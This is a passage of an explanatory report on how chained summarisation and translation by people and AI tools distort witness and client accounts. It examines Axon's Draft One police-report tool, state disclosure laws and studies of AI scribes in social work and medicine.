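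| Chain of five | IDR | MPE | CHPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.243 | 0.066 | 0.543 |
| LLaMA3 | 0.143 | 0.057 | 0.266 |
| Mistral-Saba | 0.113 | 0.092 | 0.297 |
| Compound Beta | 0.206 | 0.031 | 0.178 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.184 | 0.053 | 0.337 |
| GEMMA | 0.168 | 0.039 | 0.300 |

People did worse than every model on IDR and CHPI, and worse than all but Mistral-Saba on MPE. The table therefore contradicts the paper's conclusion that model-only chains drift the most and human-only chains are more stable.

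The measures also have problems. MPE gives the same perfect score of zero to a fact that a step certainly preserved and to one that has completely disappeared, because −p log p is 0 when p is 1 and approaches 0 as p approaches 0. IDR compares each text only with the one before it, so a chain that drops the sister at step 1 and then copies the result four times would have a low IDR. CHPI does compare each text with the original, but it is 1 minus the paper's separate entailment score. The two figures add up to 1 for nearly every chain, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

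The paper also shows signs of carelessness. The limitations section says that all the model steps used LLaMA3-8B, although the table lists five systems. The reference for Compound Beta, which had the best CHPI, is a paper about insurance risk.

Acharjee and colleagues also tested mixed chains, in which a model summarised a person's summary or a person summarised a model's. They report that both kinds beat the human-only and model-only chains on entailment. But the mixed chains had only two steps, while the others had five, so the mixed chains had fewer chances to introduce errors. Even so, Compound Beta's five-step chain scored slightly higher than either kind of mixed chain. The researchers suggest that a model can use its knowledge of language to restore content that a human summariser left out, but the inequality they cite implies that any such restoration is a guess.

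A fairly large gap remains on the entailment check, where the average probability that a text followed from the original was 46% for people and 66% to 82% for models. The check is itself a model and may score human wording more harshly. Still, the result is some evidence that models add less than people do when both work from a text in front of them. It is weaker evidence about police work, because these people were not trained interviewers writing up a conversation they had just had.

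### Chaining compared with shortening

A 50-word summary of a 195-word article will leave things out even if somebody writes it directly from the original. Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't compare their final texts with direct summaries of the same length, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the chain and how much from the shortening.

An earlier experiment with people, *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019), did separate the two. It used 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. One online worker cut an abstract to 1,000 characters, another cut that version to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and 64. A separate group wrote summaries of the same lengths straight from the abstract. The researchers checked which facts had survived in eight summaries of each kind per abstract at each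 length.

The chained summaries did worse than direct summaries, and the biggest losses were in the most important information. At the same length, they stated a study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the link reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. As one chain shortened this, the qualification became harder to follow, and the last summary contradicted the finding.

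The chain also affected which kinds of facts remained. Of the facts kept in full in the 64-character summaries, 29% described the participants when the summary came from a chain, compared with 14% when it came directly from the abstract. Conclusions made up 4% and 13%, respectively. A worker in the middle of a chain can't judge what mattered to the original authors, so a minor fact that is still there looks as important as any other.

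The experiment confirms that survival at one step is not a simple guide to survival at the next, since key words became more likely to survive as the chain went on and facts became less likely to. A late summary may therefore contain all the right terms, such as "coffee" and "mortality", but get their relationship wrong.

But an intermediate summary can also help. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked separately at summaries written from the best summary in the previous step. These preserved most kinds of facts as well as or better than summaries written directly from the abstract, probably because workers found a clear 500-character text easier to understand than a dense abstract. The exceptions were the overall conclusion of the study described in the abstract and the general description of what it had tested, which direct summaries preserved better.

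The good summary contained less information than the abstract, which is consistent with the data processing inequality, but the next worker made better use of it. Similarly, an accurate summary of a rambling interview could help a caseworker understand the transcript. A bad summary would make the transcript harder to understand, and the workers in the experiment couldn't tell which kind they had received.

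### Chains of translation

An account that passes through an interpreter and then translation software has already been through a chain before anyone summarises it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times, then measured how many statements in the result were still supported by the original.

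When models translated news articles through Thai, accuracy fell about five times as fast as it did through French. The researchers think this is partly because the models had seen less Thai in training. When the researchers used both languages in each round and chose between two models for every translation, the original supported only 6% of the statements after ten rounds.

In one news item, a load of slabs fell off a lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000, and the driver was fined. After two rounds of translation into Thai and back, the text was still recognisable, though the car was now only damaged. After ten, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because of a falling rock. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after an explosion. The figure 50,000 was there throughout, so a check for the figure alone would have missed its change from the value of a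 car to a fine and then to compensation.

Nobody would translate a witness statement 100 times, and larger models should do better than these, which had seven to nine billion parameters. The difference between languages is probably the more useful finding for asylum cases, where claimants may speak languages with even less training data than Thai.

### What limits the loss

Narrower instructions help. Mohamed and colleagues found that models preserved more facts when a request to translate also told them not to add, omit or change any detail. Perez and colleagues found that texts converged least when the model was asked to rephrase without changing the meaning, more when it was asked to take inspiration from the text, and most when it was asked to continue it. "Share the important parts" leaves a model much more room to change the text than "keep every hedge and say who reported each event".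 But Belem and colleagues found that instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem without removing it.

A model's *temperature* controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. In the translation chains, setting the temperature close to zero kept the facts nearly stable after a slight drop in the first two rounds. But when Belem and colleagues made models always choose the most likely word, the paraphrases overstated certainty more often. An agency that lowered the temperature to protect names and dates might therefore lose more of the witness's doubts.

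Keeping the speaker's own wording also seems to help. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that, among equally accurate summaries, those with more of the abstract's key phrases lost less in later steps of the chain. In the example of the woman on the doorstep, keeping "maybe with a bag" would be safer than paraphrasing it.

Going back to the original at every step is probably the most effective remedy. A model that writes the prosecutor's briefing from the transcript can still make mistakes, but it doesn't carry over those in the police report. In the simple arithmetic above, a detail would then reach the fourth document 90% of the time instead of 66%, and a hedge 50% of the time instead of 6%. The direct summaries of medical abstracts also support this, as does the finding by Singha Roy and colleagues that research systems overstated less when they had the full documents.

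A drafter, whether a person or a model, could still use the summary to find the relevant passages in the transcript, then take the content from the transcript itself. This requires the transcript to stay with the file. A prosecutor who receives only the police report, for example, has no transcript to consult.

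## Drafting police reports from body-camera audio

Draft One is a program that writes the narrative part of a police report from an officer's body-camera audio. Its maker, Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, launched it in spring 2024. Prosecutors rely on police reports when they decide whether to charge someone, and the report is often the only official account of the encounter. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026) describes short-staffed departments in Michigan considering Draft One, which Axon says halves the time it takes to write a report.

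### From the recording to the signature

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (May 2026) describes the process. When the officer stops recording, the system uploads the audio and transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft. They choose which recordings to use, enter the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and pick a length between about 200 and 800 words.

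The program then suggests details the officer might add. The officer can type or dictate notes, which Axon compares to an informal memo. A language model writes a narrative from the transcript and any notes. The model gets no video, so it leaves a bracketed "INSERT" where it lacks information. The officer edits the draft, then types their name under a statement that it accurately represents their "recollection of the reported events".

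Departments using Draft One can turn on safeguards to discourage officers from signing drafts carelessly. One inserts absurd sentences that the officer must delete, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of trained squirrels. Another requires the officer to change 10% to 40% of the words, but moving or deleting words counts, so an officer can meet this requirement without correcting anything. Draft One also blocks drafts for felonies and arrests unless the department lifts the restriction.

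Much of what goes into the report leaves no trace:

| Stage | Source of the text | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and transcript | Camera, then speech recognition | Both, as evidence |
| Added notes | Officer | Only a log entry that the officer added some |
| First draft | Language model | The text, if the department has turned on retention |
| Edited versions | Officer | No history of the changes |
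| Submitted report | Officer | The final text, in the police records system |

An officer can also skip the recording and have the model write the whole narrative from their notes. The system doesn't store those notes, so the report may have no original record.

When a department creates a new category of user, the default settings let those users read transcripts and generate drafts but not play the recordings. With these settings, they can't check a draft against the audio to find out, for example, whether the transcript has dropped a "not".

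### The witness's words in the officer's report

By default the narrative is in the first person, with the officer as "I". The woman on the doorstep therefore appears as somebody the officer spoke to, and her sister as somebody the woman mentioned, if the model keeps her at all. The process never gives either sister the text to read or sign. In England and Wales, by contrast, a witness signs her own statement, which at least gives her a chance to object.

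Axon advises officers to repeat back what people tell them, because the camera "always hears your words best". The advice is sensible, because speech recognisers make far fewer errors with officers than with the public, but it may also make an officer's words pass for the woman's. Suppose she says, "I heard a door bang about ten, I think," the officer repeats, "So he left about ten," and she says, "Yeah." She then appears to have agreed to the officer's clear but wrong version. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, raises a similar worry about people who say "yeah" only to show that they are listening.

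Draft One supports only English, so Axon tells officers who speak another language to translate aloud while recording. The model then works from the officer's translation of what the witness said. Somebody could later have the original speech translated properly, but only if the recording still exists and they have a reason to doubt the officer.

Speaker errors are a general problem for such tools. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, a 2025 paper about one such system, acknowledges that the system's transcripts may attribute speech to the wrong person.

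### When the report and the testimony differ

Suppose a woman tells an officer that she heard a door and that her sister saw the man leave. The draft says, "The witness stated that he left at approximately 10 p.m.," and the officer signs it. A year later she repeats her original account in court, and a defence lawyer can ask why she told the police something different. She may never have seen the report, and she can't explain a sentence she didn't write or sign.

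The lawyer can also question the officer, who may not remember. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast from the American research institute RTI International, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn imagines an officer saying under cross-examination, "The AI wrote the report and I only signed it." Ian Adams, a criminologist and former officer, says on the podcast that people remember an event better if they write about it than if they review somebody else's text. An officer who only reviewed the draft might therefore be less able to correct it when testifying.

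The recording would show what the woman said, but not how the sentence got into the report. The transcript may have been wrong, the model may have misread it, or the officer may have changed the draft. The cause matters because a department can punish an officer for lying but will probably be more lenient with one who missed a software error. As EFF points out, an officer who did lie could blame the AI, and it would be hard to disprove that without the AI's first draft.

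### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation found

In spring 2025 EFF sent public records requests to dozens of police agencies that it believed were using Draft One. It asked for AI-drafted reports, software settings, logs, contracts, training material, policies and emails with Axon. Some agencies supplied many records, while others charged high fees or refused. EFF combined what it received with Axon's manuals and published its findings in July.

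Its main finding was that Draft One didn't save the model's draft. The officer copied the text into the report, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. Nobody could then compare the draft with the report to see what the officer had changed. If an officer generated several drafts from one recording, nobody could check whether the model had interpreted the audio differently each time.

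The audit log recorded only when an officer requested a draft, when an officer signed the acknowledgement, and when somebody changed the settings. It could show that an officer had used AI on a case, but not what the AI had written. Finding every AI-drafted report was also difficult, because an administrator had to search officer by officer or report by report. The hundreds of pages of logs that EFF received from Monroe County, New York, did not mention Draft One.

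The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida required officers who used Draft One to say so at the end of the report, so its staff could search for the name and find more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such requirement and told EFF that they couldn't produce a list. Axon could produce one, since it tracked use internally and had exported a list for police in Frederick, Colorado, who had turned the disclosure off.

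Axon had promoted the log as its main transparency measure. At a roundtable that EFF quotes, an Axon product manager said the company didn't store the drafts "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Another Axon representative there argued that an officer who writes a report in a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either.

The comparison is partly fair. The handwritten English statements from 2001 contained many errors, and nobody kept their earlier versions. EFF replies that a word-processed report has one author, whereas Draft One's text comes from a company's software and then from an officer. The practical argument for keeping the draft seems even stronger. An officer writing alone selects and rewords in their head, where nothing can be saved, but a model produces an intermediate text that costs almost nothing to store.

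### What Axon keeps now

EFF's description is now partly out of date. Axon scheduled a December 2025 release for a feature that lets American police departments retain the original AI draft, and said it was responding to new legislation. The March and May editions of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) had the same retention terms.

Draft retention is off by default. If a department turns it on, the system keeps the draft as the officer saw it before editing, but not later versions. Axon doesn't specify which version counts as the original if the officer asks the program for a longer or shorter draft before accepting one.

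How long the draft survives depends on another setting and on which Axon product the department uses:

| Where the officer used Draft One | How long a retained draft lasts |
|---|---|
| Axon Evidence, linked to the evidence policy | Until the department has deleted all the recordings behind it |
| Axon Evidence, not linked | Indefinitely |
| Axon Records | Until the department expunges the report, or redacts the narrative when partly sealing it |
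| Axon Standards | Indefinitely |

Drafts with no linked recording also last indefinitely. Administrators can now download retained drafts and produce a single report of Draft One use across the department, which EFF found they couldn't do in 2025. The log also records when somebody downloads or deletes a draft.

A lawyer who has the first draft can identify what the officer later added or removed. If "he left at approximately 10 p.m." appears only in the final report, the officer added it. If it was already in the draft, it might have come from the transcript, the model or the officer's unsaved notes. The lawyer can check the transcript, but if the detail isn't there, they can't tell whether the model invented it or took it from the notes. Saving the notes too would largely solve this problem.

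### The laws in California and Utah

Utah acted first. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or SB 180, has required police agencies to have a policy on generative AI since 7 May 2025. California's SB 524 became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AWAttorneys' *SB 524*, a law firm guide. AGORA's *California SB 524*, a copy of the text in a database of AI legislation, shows that California's law goes further than Utah's.

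| | Utah SB 180 | California SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Any police report or record written partly or wholly with generative AI | Reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation |
| Disclosure | A disclaimer that the report contains AI content | A set statement and the name of each AI program |
| Signature | The author certifies that they read and reviewed it for accuracy | The officer verifies that they reviewed it and that its facts are "true and correct" |
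| First draft | No duty to keep it | The agency keeps it as long as the official report |
| Audit trail | No duty to keep one | Who used the AI and which footage, for as long as the report |

Under California law, a draft also doesn't count as the officer's statement. This presumably protects officers who correct the model's mistakes, since a lawyer could otherwise present the correction as the officer changing their story. The law bars the vendor from selling the data or sharing it for other purposes, but lets the vendor use it to fix and improve its system.

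Neither law requires the officer to compare the report with the recording. The signature California requires is also an odd fit for testimony, because an officer can verify that the woman said her sister saw the man, but usually cannot verify that the sister saw him.

Utah's duties are narrower than California's but apply to more kinds of AI use. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* reports that some officers use publicly available AI tools. An officer who typed notes into a chatbot and pasted the answer into a report would have to disclose this in Utah. California's definition mentions camera recordings and dictated reports, so it may not cover typed notes.

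A California Assembly committee analysis lists Oakland Privacy and the Los Angeles County Board of Supervisors as supporters of SB 524, and a police chiefs' association and the Peace Officers Research Association of California as opponents. In July 2025, while legislators were still debating the bill, EFF predicted that police couldn't lawfully use Draft One under it, because the program kept no drafts. Axon's new feature makes compliance possible once someone turns it on.

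A department could also breach California law if it links drafts to its evidence retention policy and deletes recordings before reports, because the drafts would then be deleted too early. Axon warns departments that delete recordings first not to link the two. The audit trail should be easier to provide, because Draft One's log already records the user and the recordings.

Disclosure had started in California before the law required it. The district attorney in Santa Clara County had suggested that police disclose their use of Draft One in each report, and the settings EFF obtained from police in Campbell, in the same county, included an automatic disclosure.

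The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), or SB 205, would have gone further by making agencies publish which safeguards their AI tools offered and whether officers could turn them off. The state senate passed it 28–0, but the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026) shows that it came back from the House on 6 March without becoming law.

### Trials of speed

Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Axon's advertising used a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, saying that Draft One had cut report-writing time by 82%, much more than a halving.

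The only randomised trial, reported in *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), found that Draft One didn't make report writing faster or slower. The preregistered trial had 85 participants from the patrol division of a medium-sized police department. When the researchers later surveyed the officers who had used Draft One, about half said it had saved them time. Adams attributes this partly to wishful thinking, and warns police chiefs that staff may report time savings that don't show up in the recorded times.

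Police in Anchorage, Alaska, had a similar experience in a three-month trial. EFF reports that, according to their deputy chief, reviewing drafts cut into the time officers saved by not writing them. The department decided not to keep Draft One. Techdirt, an American technology news site, reports that Manchester, New Hampshire, the first department to test it, also dropped it in 2024.

The closest British evidence comes from Hertfordshire, where police tried a different tool, ADA, on video calls with victims of domestic abuse. ADA drafted witness statements, which officers corrected and witnesses then signed. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) estimated that the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, although most of the users interviewed thought it had sped up statements. There were too few cases for a firm conclusion, and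 officers were testing the software's first version while its developers were still fixing it.

All of these trials used early software. Better models could reduce the number of corrections, but officers will still need time to check each draft properly against a long recording. Officers who check their drafts least carefully are therefore likely to save the most time.

### Trials of quality

In a 2026 experiment, Adams and colleagues had 92 police supervisors rate 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which involved AI. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), officers had drafted 20 of them with Draft One. The AI reports used longer words and were harder to read. Supervisors rated them no differently overall, but significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams estimates that the accuracy rating fell from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

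This is weaker evidence than it may appear. The supervisors judged how accurate a report seemed, which isn't the same as counting its errors against the recording. Accuracy was also one of six qualities they rated, and a strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. The researchers point out that AI reports scored lower on all six, which would happen by chance only 3% of the time:

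2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031

But that calculation treats the six ratings as independent, and a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities.

Supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group, and they did no better than chance at guessing which ones involved AI. These results are hard to reconcile with the ACLU's conclusion that experienced managers aren't fooled by AI reports.

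Walley and Glasspoole-Bird made a more direct comparison, between AI and human versions of the same interview. In one interview, a woman describes what happened when she called the emergency services after her partner took tablets. In the officer's version he "knocked the phone out of my hand", while in ADA's he took the phone and disconnected the call. Only the recording could show which is right. An accidental knock and a deliberate disconnection could lead to quite different conclusions about him.

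The two versions also differ on an assault that, by the officer's dates, happened the next day. The officer wrote that the man pinned her down with his hands around her neck but didn't squeeze. ADA wrote that he assaulted her "by attempting to strangle me" and stopped "of his own accord". It also replaced "Sunday 18th February 2024" with "a Sunday morning". A prosecutor might well want the exact date and a less definite account of what the man intended, as in the officer's version.

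The AI tool ADA averaged 3.9 grammatical errors per statement across 14 statements, against 8.8 across eight written by humans, but its text was harder to read. Officers also noticed words that witnesses hadn't used, including "insidious". A witness who can't explain a word in her own statement may lose credibility in court even if the rest is accurate. One officer with dyslexia found the tool a great help, and several said they could pay more attention to the victim because they weren't taking notes. That attention could lead to better questions and so a fuller account, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a comparison of finished texts.

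### Errors and refusals

In January 2026 Techdirt covered an AI-drafted police report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog. This is the best-known error by a report-writing AI, but it is also among the least dangerous, because nobody is likely to sign such a report by mistake.

The errors that officers in Hertfordshire logged are more plausible. ADA wrote that one man had a "known history of violence", which wasn't in the interview. It said a threat was made at about 18:00, though the witness hadn't given a time. In another statement it added that the weather was clear and "there were no obstructions to my view", almost exactly the sentence that an English officer had added to a witness's statement in 2001. The model may have learned to add such details from police writing. Invented details became rarer during the trial, but omissions remained common.

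The software around the model can fail too. Axon told police in Frederick about a bug that, on at least three occasions, had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts. Axon's current guide also describes a smaller gap that lets officers copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the program prompts them to sign anything.

The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it wouldn't accept narratives written with AI assistance. In its memo, the office cited concerns about current products but said it might accept such reports once they became reliable. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use these tools, the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026). A ban like King County's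 depends on officers disclosing their use of AI, because police supervisors couldn't spot it from the writing and prosecutors are unlikely to either.

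## Care and medical notes written from recorded conversations

A social worker's or doctor's note goes into a file that other people may rely on for years, sometimes without meeting the person it describes, whereas a police report usually covers one incident. These notes also take a long time to write. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools in social care?* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on text-based work. Software meant to do some of this work has spread quickly. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using the same AI transcription tool in 2025.

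### How a conversation fills a template

Dozens of English councils have piloted a tool called Magic Notes. The social worker records a visit on a phone or laptop, and the software makes a temporary transcript. A language model then picks out the information for each heading of a set template and writes it up. The social worker checks the result and pastes it into the council's case management system.

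Hospital tools work in much the same way. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes one built by Singapore General Hospital, which labels the speaker and language of every word before GPT-4o turns the transcript into a consultation note. Doctors often use a format called SOAP, which has four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the doctor finds), assessment and plan. Social workers have their own formats, such as the 5Ps, which practitioners mention in *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025). It sorts a case into the presenting problem and the factors that predispose the client to it, trigger it, keep it going or protect against it.

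Few people describe their lives in that order, so the model has to decide what each remark is evidence of. *For the record*, a 2026 review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that a transcript only has to match what people said, while a clinical record requires judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out.

Suppose an older man tells a social worker, "I've stopped having baths since I slipped. My daughter says I'm not eating, but I have my toast. It's the dog I miss." An AI-written note of the conversation might read as follows.

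| Heading | Text in the note | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | "He has a history of falls." | He mentioned one slip |
| Personal care | "He is unable to bathe independently." | He said he had stopped, not that he couldn't |
| Nutrition | "He has a poor appetite and limited insight into his nutritional needs." | His daughter's opinion became a finding, and his disagreement became a symptom |
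| (No heading) | | The dog is gone |

Putting a speaker's words in the third person does little harm by itself, since everyone expects it in a care record. But leaving out "he said" makes the statement read as the conclusion of the social worker who wrote the note. In a SOAP note, moving "poor appetite" from the subjective section to the assessment would turn a relative's complaint into a professional judgement, even if the wording stayed the same.

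When a client mentions his dog, it may be the reason he isn't eating, or it may be small talk. Notes that include every such detail will annoy social workers, but leaving them all out will sometimes omit the explanation. Professions also differ in how much detail they want. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, a small 2026 study, psychologists rated AI notes lower for succinctness than physicians did. The researchers suggest that psychologists may care more about the personal detail that short notes lose.

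Senior staff in *Empowering Social Service with AI* suggested that a tool could add theoretical concepts to workers' reports. This might make the reports more useful to supervisors, but it would take them further from what the client said.

### What social workers reported

The largest set of first-hand accounts comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which published its study of AI transcription in social work in February 2026. CASCAIDr (2026), a British social care advice organisation, reports that the interviews took place from spring to autumn 2025 and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. There were 39 interviews. Most were with social workers, and the rest were with senior managers and people who develop or evaluate the tools, as Oliver Bruff of the Institute explained in a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools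 in social care?*

In the most serious error reported, a tool "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" although the client had "at no point" talked about it, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. The social worker noticed the sentence and removed it. If it had stayed on file, a later reader would have assumed that a trained professional had heard it and thought it worth recording.

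Tools also made less dramatic errors, such as misspelling names or using the wrong ones. One child's file included somebody talking about their cat. Bruff described notes in which details about the weather or a pet obscured what the social worker wanted recorded, such as a child's distress at their parents' arguments. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

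Social workers varied widely in how carefully they checked the notes. Some compared them line by line with what they remembered, and a few of these saved no time. Others read the note quickly for glaring errors and pasted it in, which took about two minutes. None of them said that errors had got through in their own records, but some had seen likely AI errors in their colleagues' records. If any of those colleagues were also interviewed, they had probably missed errors in their own records.

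The study's interviews can establish that errors occur and that some reach official files, but not how often, because nobody counted the notes the interviewees had produced or compared them with recordings. Bruff attributes this gap partly to the councils' own evaluations, which tend to measure time saved rather than the quality of the records. But some better-resourced councils carried out in-depth evaluations, including ones that involved people with experience of care.

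The tools also had benefits, and the interviewees were overwhelmingly enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved only a few minutes. One could see four times as many people a month. Others were working normal hours for the first time in years, and several said they listened better without a laptop between them and the family. Some felt that the tool recorded things they would otherwise have forgotten, which helps preserve the person's account. Parker, an associate director of the Institute, accepts that responsible use of the tools may produce records as good as a stretched social worker's own notes, or better, which is a reasonable guess until the records are compared with recordings.

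Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, told the same CELCIS webinar that staff in a pilot there had saved up to nine hours a week. Morgan called the tool "a Dictaphone and a typist", but unlike a typist, these tools also leave out some of what was said. Morgan's council requires staff to edit every note, and has managers check that records are personal to the family and don't look as if AI had written them. Making records personal is a good aim, but removing signs of AI could make it harder for a judge to find out how the text was produced. The Institute wants AI use to be easier for decision-makers to identify.

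### When the recording outranks the visit

In a South Korean trial described in *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave four social workers an AI note-taker called Care Fish for two weeks of home visits to older people. The social workers said it saved effort and showed them information they had missed during the interview. They corrected its errors when they re-entered the notes into their existing systems.

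But the workers began to treat the recording and the AI's citations as authoritative, and to compare their own observations against them. Joung and colleagues argue that this reinforced an existing hierarchy, in which an institution's ways of knowing count for more than what the worker sees or the client says. Suppose a woman says she is eating well, but the social worker notices that her fridge is empty. The AI can cite what the woman said but has nothing to cite for the fridge, so the worker's observation may look like the weaker evidence even though it is better. Being recorded also changed how clients and workers spoke, so the original record of such a visit is itself partly a product of the tool.

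A study of four people over two weeks can't show how common these effects are. But the finding complicates the case for source links, because a link proves only that somebody said something.

### Medical notes checked against the conversation

Medicine has the measurements that social work lacks, mostly from simulated appointments. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms Using Simulated Ambulatory Encounters*, played recordings of 14 such appointments, averaging 13 minutes, to four commercial tools and one free one. Clinical experts had already listed the key details each note should contain. The researchers marked every detail as correct, partly correct, missing or wrong, and two clinicians judged how much harm each error could do.

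On average, the tools left out about 20% of the key details, got 3% wrong and got another 3% partly right.

| Tool | Missing, partly right or wrong | Missing | Errors per visit that could cause moderate to severe harm | Quality score (9 to 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 13% | 2.6 | 35.0 |
| B | 23% | 18% | 1.9 | 38.4 |
| C | 22% | 17% | 1.4 | 39.4 |
| D | 23% | 19% | 3.0 | 35.5 |
| E (free) | 46% | 34% | 6.2 | 32.3 |

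Even the best paid tool lost about one key detail in eight, though the free tool worsened the averages. Some of the lost details could only have come from the patient. For example, two tools omitted a pregnant woman's statement that she was allergic to aspirin. Nine of the 13 most dangerous errors involved omissions, which are hard to catch because the doctor has to remember what the note left out.

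The speech recognition transcripts contained about 14 significant errors per visit, but only a fifth of these reached the note. The model must have left out most of the missing details during drafting.

The quality score comes from the PDQI-9, a standard questionnaire on which reviewers rate whether a note is accurate, thorough, organised, succinct and so on. Tool C scored significantly higher than tool A, although it left out slightly more. Reviewers evidently reward notes that read well, so a good score is weak evidence that a note preserves the patient's account.

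An earlier simulation, *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, found a similar pattern in draft notes from two other products. Errors appeared in 31 of the 44 drafts, and of the 127 errors in total, 69% were omissions and 8% were additions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in the output of all six primary care tools it tested, though it rated every tool's notes good or excellent.

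Additions are rarer but can be alarming. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province had chosen 20 approved suppliers. Each supplier had run its tool on the same two simulated appointments, and medical evaluators had compared the notes with the conversations. Nine tools invented content, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note.

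All 20 won approval anyway, because accuracy counted for 4% of the total score and had no pass mark. The evaluators also didn't watch the suppliers produce the notes, so suppliers could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best attempt. But two recordings are limited evidence for judging any tool, and a doctor would normally edit these drafts. JMIR, a medical publisher, reports that Ontario physicians objected to the audit. One geriatrician it interviewed said they can now look patients in the eye and get home half an hour earlier.

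A narrower task gives much better results. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a tool that could also see the medicine packets as it recorded simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 items (2%) wrong, ten of them by omission, and it recorded one patient's prawn allergy as "no known allergy". For a medication history, the tool has a known set of fields to fill and packets to read, but it has no such help when it records a patient's explanation of why she stopped taking her tablets.

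### Compared with a clinician's own note

Clinicians leave things out too, especially if they write their notes at the end of a long day. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology in an outpatient context* compared 18 pairs of notes, each with one note by a clinician and one by AI for the same appointment. On a version of the PDQI, the AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI's lead was largest on organisation and thoroughness, where it scored 4.56 out of 5 against 3.94. It scored slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 against 4.83, a total difference of about three points across the 18 pairs.

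Another study compared AI-assisted notes with those of human scribes, who write the doctor's notes during the appointment. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes this study, by Morey and colleagues, of 710 emergency department visits. The AI-assisted notes were comparable in quality to the scribes' notes for adult patients but worse for children. Doctors also typed more with the AI than with a human scribe.

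These results suggest that for adults an AI draft is about as good as a busy clinician's note. But they come from reviewers' ratings, and nobody in these comparisons counted how many of the patient's statements each kind of note left out. *AI Scribes*, a February 2026 editorial, similarly complains that researchers have fairly good evidence that the tools save time but are only starting to measure harm.

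### Patients who speak through an interpreter

AI scribes can also carry an interpreter's mistakes into medical notes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five appointments between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or parent, with 20 deliberate interpreter errors across the scripts. One AI tool carried 11 of the errors into its notes, and another carried 12.

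The two tools reproduced eight and ten of the ten errors in interpreting patients' speech, but only three and two of the ten in interpreting the clinician's, even though both sides' original words were on the recording. In one script the patient says, "I do not hear that well", and the interpreter leaves it out. The first tool then writes in its note that the patient has "no other hearing problems", which contradicts what she said.

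The tools sometimes did better than the interpreter. When a parent said that a child wheezed and the interpreter didn't pass it on, the first tool still recorded the wheezing, apparently from the Spanish. The test was small and used versions from August 2025, but it shows that a tool can recover a patient's own words if it uses them as the source.

### Where the note goes next

Care and medical notes are used to write other documents. Social workers in *Empowering Social Service with AI* described piecing together information from many pages of case notes to write and justify an assessment. A hospital doctor writes a discharge summary from the notes of a whole stay, and the family doctor may see only the summary. Some of these later steps now have AI tools too. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) reports that the British government's flagship AI projects include one for discharge summaries.

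The man who said he had his toast could be harmed by this. "Limited insight into his nutritional needs" might become "lacks insight" in his care plan and "possible cognitive decline" in a referral to a memory clinic. The clinic's doctor would reasonably assume that a social worker had seen signs of decline. Each writer would have relied on a colleague's record without knowing that the claim began with a disagreement about breakfast.

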